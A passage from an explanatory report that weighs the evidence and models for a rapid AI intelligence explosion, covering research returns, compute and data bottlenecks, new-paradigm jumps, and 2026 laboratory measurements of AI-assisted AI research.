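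Growth would also slow as the software approached its limits. Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity, as usually happens in nature, but nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each discovery instantly made every AI researcher more productive. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

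In the last row of the table, an eleventh doubling would take half as long as the tenth, and so on forever. If nothing got in the way, efficiency would become infinite at 12 months. Ord shows that efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time unless generation times shrink to zero. Each generation adds only a finite amount, and if every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many can finish before any given date. The total on that date is therefore finite, however large the individual gains.

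Shrinking towards zero isn't always enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continuing in the same way, add up to one year, so infinitely many of them fit into it. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord's theorem states that there is a vertical asymptote if and only if two things are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
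2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

The first condition is the harder one to meet. If round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, the gains are enormous, but there is no asymptote. There is an asymptote if round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A.

Ord thinks generation times probably have a floor. A loop that involves a new way of making chips takes decades, and one that involves better pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But that changes only a small part of the system, and the AI would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. If each round multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor, growth speeds up until generation times reach the floor. It then continues as a much faster exponential before levelling off.

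FOOM doesn't require infinite growth, so this result matters less than it may seem. If r = 2 again, but each doubling needs a new model that takes at least a month to build, ten doublings take 17.5 months instead of 12. From the fourth onwards, efficiency doubles every month, or about 4,000-fold a year. If each model takes at least six months to build, progress never speeds up and the ten doublings take five years. The minimum build time therefore matters far more than whether the curve has an asymptote. Ord himself warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

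Eth and Davidson see the need to retrain models as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, but they argue that better algorithms can also shorten training. If a training run takes four months and efficiency then improves 16-fold, the laboratory can train an equally good model in about a week, or spend a month training one with four times the effective compute. Each option uses up some of the gain, so retraining slows the explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

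### Are the returns high enough?

Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. The compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 months in the game of Go and about every 8 months in language modelling. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts λ/β above 1.

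Ho and Whitfill (2025) are less sure. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated the returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the estimates ranged from below 1 to above it, and Ho and Whitfill considered the data on both research effort and results very imperfect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the newest calibration, has both efficiency and research effort growing threefold a year, so the ratio is exactly 1. But the ratio depends heavily on estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ widely. With the same growth in research effort but Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for efficiency, the ratio is 2.1, which implies a strong explosion. If the threefold estimate overstates the growth rate by a factor of nine, as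 Parker Whitfill's note on selection bias suggests it may, the ratio is about 0.11, which implies a rapid fizzle.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the loop as it works now, with AI assisting human researchers. They multiplied three quantities:

- the return to research, which they set at 1;
- the extra research effort that results from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
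- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is roughly 6.5.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, which requires each ECI point to add at least 15 percent to research effort. They estimated the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic engineers reported over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That makes the product about 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold speed-up over those 16 points.

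This product is the closest anyone has come to measuring k, and it is below 1, which matches Millidge's conclusion. But it is based on a scaling law for ability, where he used one for loss, and it includes the effect on research, which he left out.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect of each point to keep growing. If the return to research were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But that return may be too high for recent years, because laboratories have started using far more AI labour and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold. So the calculation is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than that it is safely below the threshold.

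Better measurements still couldn't settle the question, because r can change as AI improves. Ord points out that a vertical asymptote depends on the entire future course of growth, which can't be determined from a short period. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, that pattern could continue forever without ability ever becoming infinite. He still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and suggests that companies should also report their generation times.

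The choice of measure can also mislead. If an AI stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between failures would become infinite, even though it might still be unable to do anything outside that set.

### Would experiments run short of compute?

The growth model so far assumes that research needs only labour. But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

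Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined research compute K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose γ is 0.5, compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour increases a million-fold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 250,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles.

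The condition for an explosion on fixed chips therefore depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ) × λ is greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

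Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they put σ at 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

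They also tried a version in which research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

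The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. A different but constant share would matter little, but if the share changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption determines how many large experiments a company could run. The assumed share also looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent.

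The crux is whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Their reply holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of performance, but not if a useful experiment must always use, say, a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In that case, Whitfill and Wu explain, better algorithms improve the experiment and the full run equally, and the number of experiments stays the same.

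AI researchers might get around this by learning more from small experiments. If they could predict the results of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 times as many experiments. But to keep an explosion going, they would have to keep getting better at such predictions. They would also risk overlooking the next invention like the transformer.

A shortage of training compute could also limit the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where ability equals T × min(A, T), with T as training compute and A as the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, ability stays at T² until the laboratory gets more chips. They base this on the finding by Gundlach and others that the largest past gains from algorithms appeared mainly at large scale. But researchers may have found methods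 that suit large scale because they expected more compute. If their supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at the scale they had.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt.

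The fourth premise is strongest here. If research needs a fixed proportion of large experiments, a huge population of AI researchers would soon run out of useful work. A company could sell its AI's services and buy more chips. This loop might also accelerate, but it would be slower because someone has to build the chips.

### Would training data run short?

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (Dearnaley, 2023) argues that a shortage of suitable training data would slow self-improvement even if chips didn't. A language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text. A much larger model would imitate them more accurately, but it would have no examples of anyone far more intelligent. Dearnaley guesses that a model could extrapolate somewhat beyond the cleverest people. To go much further, it would have to write a new training set at its own level, at least as large as the internet.

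He expects each new training set to take more compute to produce than the last. Suppose the next generation of AI needs twice as many parameters to be twice as capable. By the Chinchilla rule, it also needs about twice as much text. Each word takes twice as much compute to produce, because a model of twice the size has to write it, so the whole set takes four times as much. If available compute has only doubled, each generation takes twice as long as the one before. This corresponds to r = 0 in the growth equation. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take more than 500 years.

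The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Dearnaley admits that he chose the growth rate of compute partly because it gave an interesting result, and he expects compute to grow much faster at first. He also measures capability by IQ and assumes that a mind with an IQ of 240 needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters as one with an IQ of 100. But IQ scores only rank people against one another, so their ratios have no clear meaning. Also, a model can learn more from a text than its author knew. For example, understanding the physics as well as the physicist does helps a model predict the results in a physics paper.

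In a postscript, Dearnaley makes a large exception for mathematics, simulated environments and perhaps programming, where an AI can train on those of its own solutions that pass a check. He thinks an AI might become far superhuman this way, but doubts this would extend to every skill FOOM requires, because in most sciences it takes much longer to find out whether a result is correct and valuable.

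Some AI research can be checked automatically. A program can measure whether a change lowers a model's loss, but not whether a new line of research will prove useful in two years. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that people use in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research, so software efficiency could run away while AI remained mediocre at work that is hard to check. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's methods succeed where there is no clear way to score the output.

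Dearnaley argues that more intelligent models won't automatically learn more from each sentence, because gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters by the same rule however intelligent the model has become. That is a good reason not to expect pretraining to become more efficient by itself. But an AI researcher could replace the learning rule, and people show that it is possible to learn to reason from far less text. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from much less data while optimizing its benchmark scores, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

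## Could a better paradigm arrive suddenly?

Brains are evidence that a far better way to learn may exist, and the transformer showed that a new design can improve the scaling exponent. But a better paradigm would bring FOOM, or something equally fast, only if AI systems built on it went from their first useful results to vastly superhuman ability within months. If that took ten years, the power-law argument would be wrong about the exponent but still right that progress is gradual.

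### A superintelligence in a basement

Byrnes makes a detailed case for a sudden arrival. He thinks large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent because they lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He expects someone to find this core by working out how the human cortex learns. The cortex has roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and Byrnes regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. The same brain design let people invent farming, science and rockets without further evolution for those tasks.

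Byrnes expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 more person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything impressive. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs. He also expects training to take about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, which he says a team might do with ten data-centre chips in a couple of weeks. Ten chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would do about 10^22 in that time, so his figures roughly agree.

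He expects the new paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and a single training run might get it there in a week.

Byrnes's main reason is that LLMs quickly became useful by imitating human text, but he sees no clear way for imitation to take them far beyond human knowledge. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until its algorithm was nearly complete. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of each game. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work. Developers could also enlarge a brain-like AI, speed it up, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

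None of this requires recursive self-improvement, which Byrnes thinks would only shorten an already short period. Such a jump wouldn't strictly be FOOM, because AI improving AI wouldn't cause it, but it would be just as fast.

The compute estimate is one weak point. It is about a fifth of Cannell's lowest figure for the computation a brain performs over 32 years, and it depends on Byrnes's views about which of the brain's computations matter. His view of LLMs also looks less secure than it did in June 2025. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, but by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks without help.

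### Would a weaker version come first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's essay, argued for a slower takeoff. He expects someone to have an inefficient version of the method before anyone has the complete one. That version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, so only an organisation with a huge data centre could build it. Greenblatt expects it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

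He also doubts that a new paradigm would be quick to develop just because its core is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but turning that core into today's models took many years.

Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best Go player to better than any human, while its total compute rose less than threefold. Greenblatt cautions that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play in Go, a rise of 5.5 standard deviations in human skill, takes 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same rise would take about 40,000 times the compute.

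How easily a company could get 300 times the compute depends on how much the first human-level system uses. If that system ran on ten chips, a large company could give it 3,000 the next day, but if it already filled the largest data centre, the company would have to wait for factories to make more chips. Greenblatt's reply therefore relies on his claim that people will first get the new method to work at enormous scale.

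Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version with LLMs, or train it partly by imitation, so that it becomes useful sooner and improves more gradually. Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way, just as a person who automatically repeated whatever others said would learn less than one who asked what they meant. He suggested that LLMs are like the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well but were a different kind of system from AlphaGo. Greenblatt answered that this comparison implies LLMs will automate a large share of human work first, and that the new paradigm will then overtake the best humans over a year or two using vast resources.

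Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each of the brain's tricks must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such tricks, researchers might get a modest AI from the first few and need years to find the rest. But people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Someone else pointed out that a copied steam engine may not run until the last part is in place.

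Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group built powerful AI. He thought smaller jumps were more likely, and put the chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent before AI becomes wildly superhuman.

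### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursors

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a more general argument for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build that first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. Christiano therefore predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in one year. Even this slower takeoff would be fast, since an economy that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

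Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument online. Christiano reasoned that AI's contribution to research would start small and grow smoothly until it matched the human contribution. After that, he expected AI's usefulness to double in about a year, rather than in weeks. He also said that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, all the later doublings would take only a year in total. So his gradual start could still end in an explosion, and much of the disagreement is about what the world looks like beforehand.

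Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist, but denied that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design, but they haven't traveled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He knew of no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin that used nearly all of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission triggers an average of 0.999 more, but grows if it triggers 1.001. Similarly, he argued, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from having much effect on economic output.

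Christiano attributed AlphaGo's rapid progress to investment. Individual programmers had set the previous records in Go, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He didn't expect a similar jump in a field where companies spend enormous sums, because they would already have found the easy improvements.

Events since 2021 have mostly favoured Christiano. He predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually and speed up programming a great deal before any explosion. He also expected investment to rise towards trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. AI coding ability has risen fairly steadily and investment has soared. Greenblatt considers the investment only modest evidence for a gradual takeoff, about two to one. It is even weaker evidence about a paradigm nobody has found, because the steady progress so far has come from scaling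 and refining the present one.

### What happens when two curves cross

How sudden a discovery looks also depends on how it changes the scaling curve. An improvement in the constant factor shows up even in small experiments, and the jump it causes is only as large as the factor itself. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a discovery that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten is equivalent to one year of progress at that pace.

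A better exponent can stay hidden. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.15 and a new one has 0.30, but the new method starts with a much worse constant. The two perform equally well at 10^22 operations. In this invented example, the reducible loss at that point counts as 1:

| Training operations | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Operations the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
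| 10^18 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 10^14 |
| 10^20 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10^22 |
| 10^24 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10^26 |
| 10^26 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 10^30 |

A team that can run only 10^18 operations finds that the new method has four times the loss, and may abandon it. A team that tests it at two sizes is more likely to see its promise, because between 10^18 and 10^20 operations the old method's loss falls by a factor of two and the new method's by a factor of four.

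Suppose a company has chips that perform 10^24 operations a day, enough to reach the crossing point in about 15 minutes. A one-day run puts the new method 100-fold ahead in effective compute, and a 100-day run puts it 10,000-fold ahead, which is about four years of progress at the recent pace. Almost the whole lead arrives within months because the chips already exist. If hardware were scarce, the lead would grow gradually as companies built more chips. After this jump, each tenfold increase in compute is worth as much as a 100-fold increase was before.

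The size of the jump depends on the gap between the exponents. If the exponents were those Gundlach's team measured for LSTMs and modern transformers, and the crossing point stayed the same, the new method's lead at 10^26 operations would be about 36-fold, or roughly a year and a half of progress. The new method might also run poorly on existing chips, which suit the large matrix multiplications that today's networks use.

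### When scaling starts to work

A third possibility is that extra compute hardly helps until someone discovers a method that scales. This happened in computer Go. Until 2006, most strong programs judged positions with hand-written rules, and faster computers added little because the rules were often wrong. Monte Carlo tree search instead plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end, counts the wins, and spends more of its later games on the most promising moves. More games give better estimates, so programs began to gain strength fairly steadily with each doubling of compute. Even so, it took another ten years and the addition of neural networks before AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

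In August 2026, Beren Millidge argued that neural networks went through a similar change. Scaling works only when five conditions hold together:

1. The training objective keeps rewarding a better model of the data and offers no easy way to cheat.
2. The data contain an almost endless supply of patterns that the model can learn.
3. The architecture can represent those patterns and stays numerically stable as it grows.
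4. The optimizer keeps making progress throughout training.
5. The hardware and software can handle training at large scale.

Researchers could meet four of these conditions and still see little benefit from larger models. Meeting the last one would then make years of earlier work and all the available compute useful at once. A future paradigm could likewise look worthless today because one condition is still unmet.

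The conditions can also slow a new paradigm down. Each becomes harder to meet as models grow, and Millidge points out that a small programming error can be almost harmless in a small model but ruin a large one. A company that scaled up an unfamiliar method 10,000-fold would probably have several failed runs first. But it would already have the data centres and engineers that earlier developers lacked. Byrnes notes that going from the first LLMs to GPT-4 took only five years, even though companies had to build much of that capacity along the way.

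### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record normally rises by two units a year, a rise of 200 units in five years is 100 years of progress, or 95 more than expected.

Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Some of those trends were too irregular to tell clearly what would have happened otherwise. Counting only the clear cases, 12 trends had a jump of at least a century, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology generally.

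Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a new principle can change everything at once. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak. The first version of a better learning method might likewise be powerful but expensive, as Greenblatt expects.

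Transatlantic flight is closer to the crossing curves. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which ocean liners didn't average until about 1909. Aeroplanes got faster much more quickly than ships, but at first they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The first one to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of steady improvement in aeroplanes appeared as a sudden jump in the transatlantic speed record.

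AI Impacts checked two cases in AI and found no such jump in either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, didn't cause one in the contest's error rate either, although there were only two earlier years to compare it with.

Reasoning models didn't cause a ten-year jump either when they arrived in September 2024. Ten years of progress at the earlier pace would have been 60 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the record has risen by only about 30 in the roughly two years since. It is now rising more than twice as fast as before. Progress in superconductors also sped up after a new material in 1987, when the record temperature went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7, but that material caused a large jump as well.

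These results are weaker evidence against FOOM than they seem, because AI already improves so quickly. At tenfold a year, ten years of progress would be a ten-billion-fold gain in effective compute. The 10,000-fold lead in the crossing example would be only a four-year jump, which is too small for AI Impacts to count but could still matter enormously near human level.

### Who is betting on something else?

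Several well-funded companies are trying to find a better paradigm. Transformer's 2026 survey, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes three main approaches. Some companies build world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Others want AI to learn by trial and error without first imitating people. A smaller group combines LLMs with explicit concepts and logical rules.

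| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that also learn from acting | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion in 2026 |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million in its latest round |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Trial and error from the start | Over $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | LLMs with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

AMI Labs is the company of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who wants models to predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel or word. A robot using an earlier Meta model of this kind followed commands to move objects it had never seen. Most other world models generate video, and their environments tend to stay usable for only a few minutes. Odyssey's chief executive compared today's systems to GPT-2. Scaling them up will be harder than scaling GPT-2 was, because useful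 first-person video is much scarcer than text.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence. The company has no product yet. Unreasonable Labs says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible material modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two Transformer journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert.

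None of these results threatens the second premise, because none shows a scaling curve steeper than the transformer's. Several newer network designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, have roughly matched transformers without clearly beating them. That could mean that the transformer is close to a limit, or that all these designs share the same weakness. The lack of a breakthrough at the start-ups is weak evidence against Byrnes's scenario, since he expects the crucial work to come from researchers who publish small experiments that few people notice.

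The leading AI companies are also looking for a better paradigm. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that general AI still needs one or two big ideas. LLMs might find those ideas themselves. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks a scaled-up model could do research and so invent a better way to learn, but he doubts LLMs will get beyond their own paradigm any time soon.

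## What has AI-assisted AI research shown so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems. We can use these to begin to check whether the loop that FOOM requires has started, and whether it is speeding up.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI's researchers give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. The company estimates how often an agent finishes a task without help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that the success rate rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October. Rates for particular kinds of work, some of them reported by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), vary widely:

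| Task | Agents succeed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents do best at work that is mostly watching and explaining, and worst at building complicated software. OpenAI warns that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as well as greater ability.

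In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each attempt succeeded, so we can't compare this success rate directly with OpenAI's.

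Anthropic also tested research judgment. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time by April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

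The biggest ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. The pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began working well only after Codex suggested a change.

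### From more code to faster progress

Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than a factor of eight, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it eight times faster makes the researcher only 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already reached it, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

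Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the extra code implies for research. Under several standard economic models, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with this conclusion. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

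Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. One meaning of that claim is that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes this as very unlikely. By October, staff who used the best internal model were reporting a 12-fold gain in informal polls.

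Experiments give good reason to distrust such estimates. In METR's first controlled trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use early-2025 AI, though they believed it had saved them time. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that some of the same programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took only 4 percent less time. METR thinks the real gain may be much larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefit most.

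A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR studied this for 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of it to AI.

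This result is surprising if research has strongly diminishing returns. On the industry-wide figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 a year, with hardware and spending contributing a factor of 3.75 and better algorithms a factor of 3. If benchmark scores follow the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their pace requires effective compute to grow by a factor of about 127 a year. If hardware and spending keep growing at their old rate, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 34 instead of 3. Anthropic's own figures may differ.

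Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR warns that Anthropic's index focuses on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

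OpenAI's results look less dramatic. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier since late 2024, despite the huge increase in the use of agents. The two figures cover different periods and models, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer for safety reasons. Still, they show that a laboratory can use far more AI labour without its models obviously improving twice as fast.

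Even Anthropic's doubled pace would be too slow for FOOM if it stayed constant. At a factor of 127 a year, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes about 17 months. Estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in the documentation for one recent model to 1.7 for another and 1.9 in METR's report, which hints that the pace is still rising. But some of that increase comes from including newer unreleased models in the data, and three estimates over a few months are too few to establish a trend.

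### What kinds of improvement has AI found?

Most of the publicly known improvements that AI has made to AI are constant-factor gains. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google used it to schedule work in its data centres and to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one of the basic calculations in training its Gemini models.

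In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives an agent the training code for a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss falls. Over about two days the agent found roughly 20 improvements, including better optimizer settings and a missing scaling factor. The improvements also worked on a larger model.

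Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task of making some training code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.

| Improvement | Size of the gain | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Constant factor |
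| AlphaEvolve's data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Constant factor |
| Karpathy's automated experiments | Training time 11% shorter | Constant factor |
| Claude on Anthropic's speed test | 52 times faster than the starting code | Constant factor |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Better exponent, but not for learning |

Anthropic cautions that the size of the 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Real training code has much less waste, so the gain doesn't mean that real training could become 52 times faster. In the last row, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with one fewer multiplication than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Applying the new method repeatedly to larger matrices makes the number of multiplications grow as the matrix width to the power 2.79, rather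 than 2.81. Mathematicians already knew of methods with much lower exponents, and none of these methods changes how quickly a network learns from data.

No public result shows AI finding a better scaling exponent or a new paradigm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five-minute runs like Karpathy's would miss a method that outperforms others only at large scale. A lab that had found a steeper scaling curve would also have strong reason to keep it secret.

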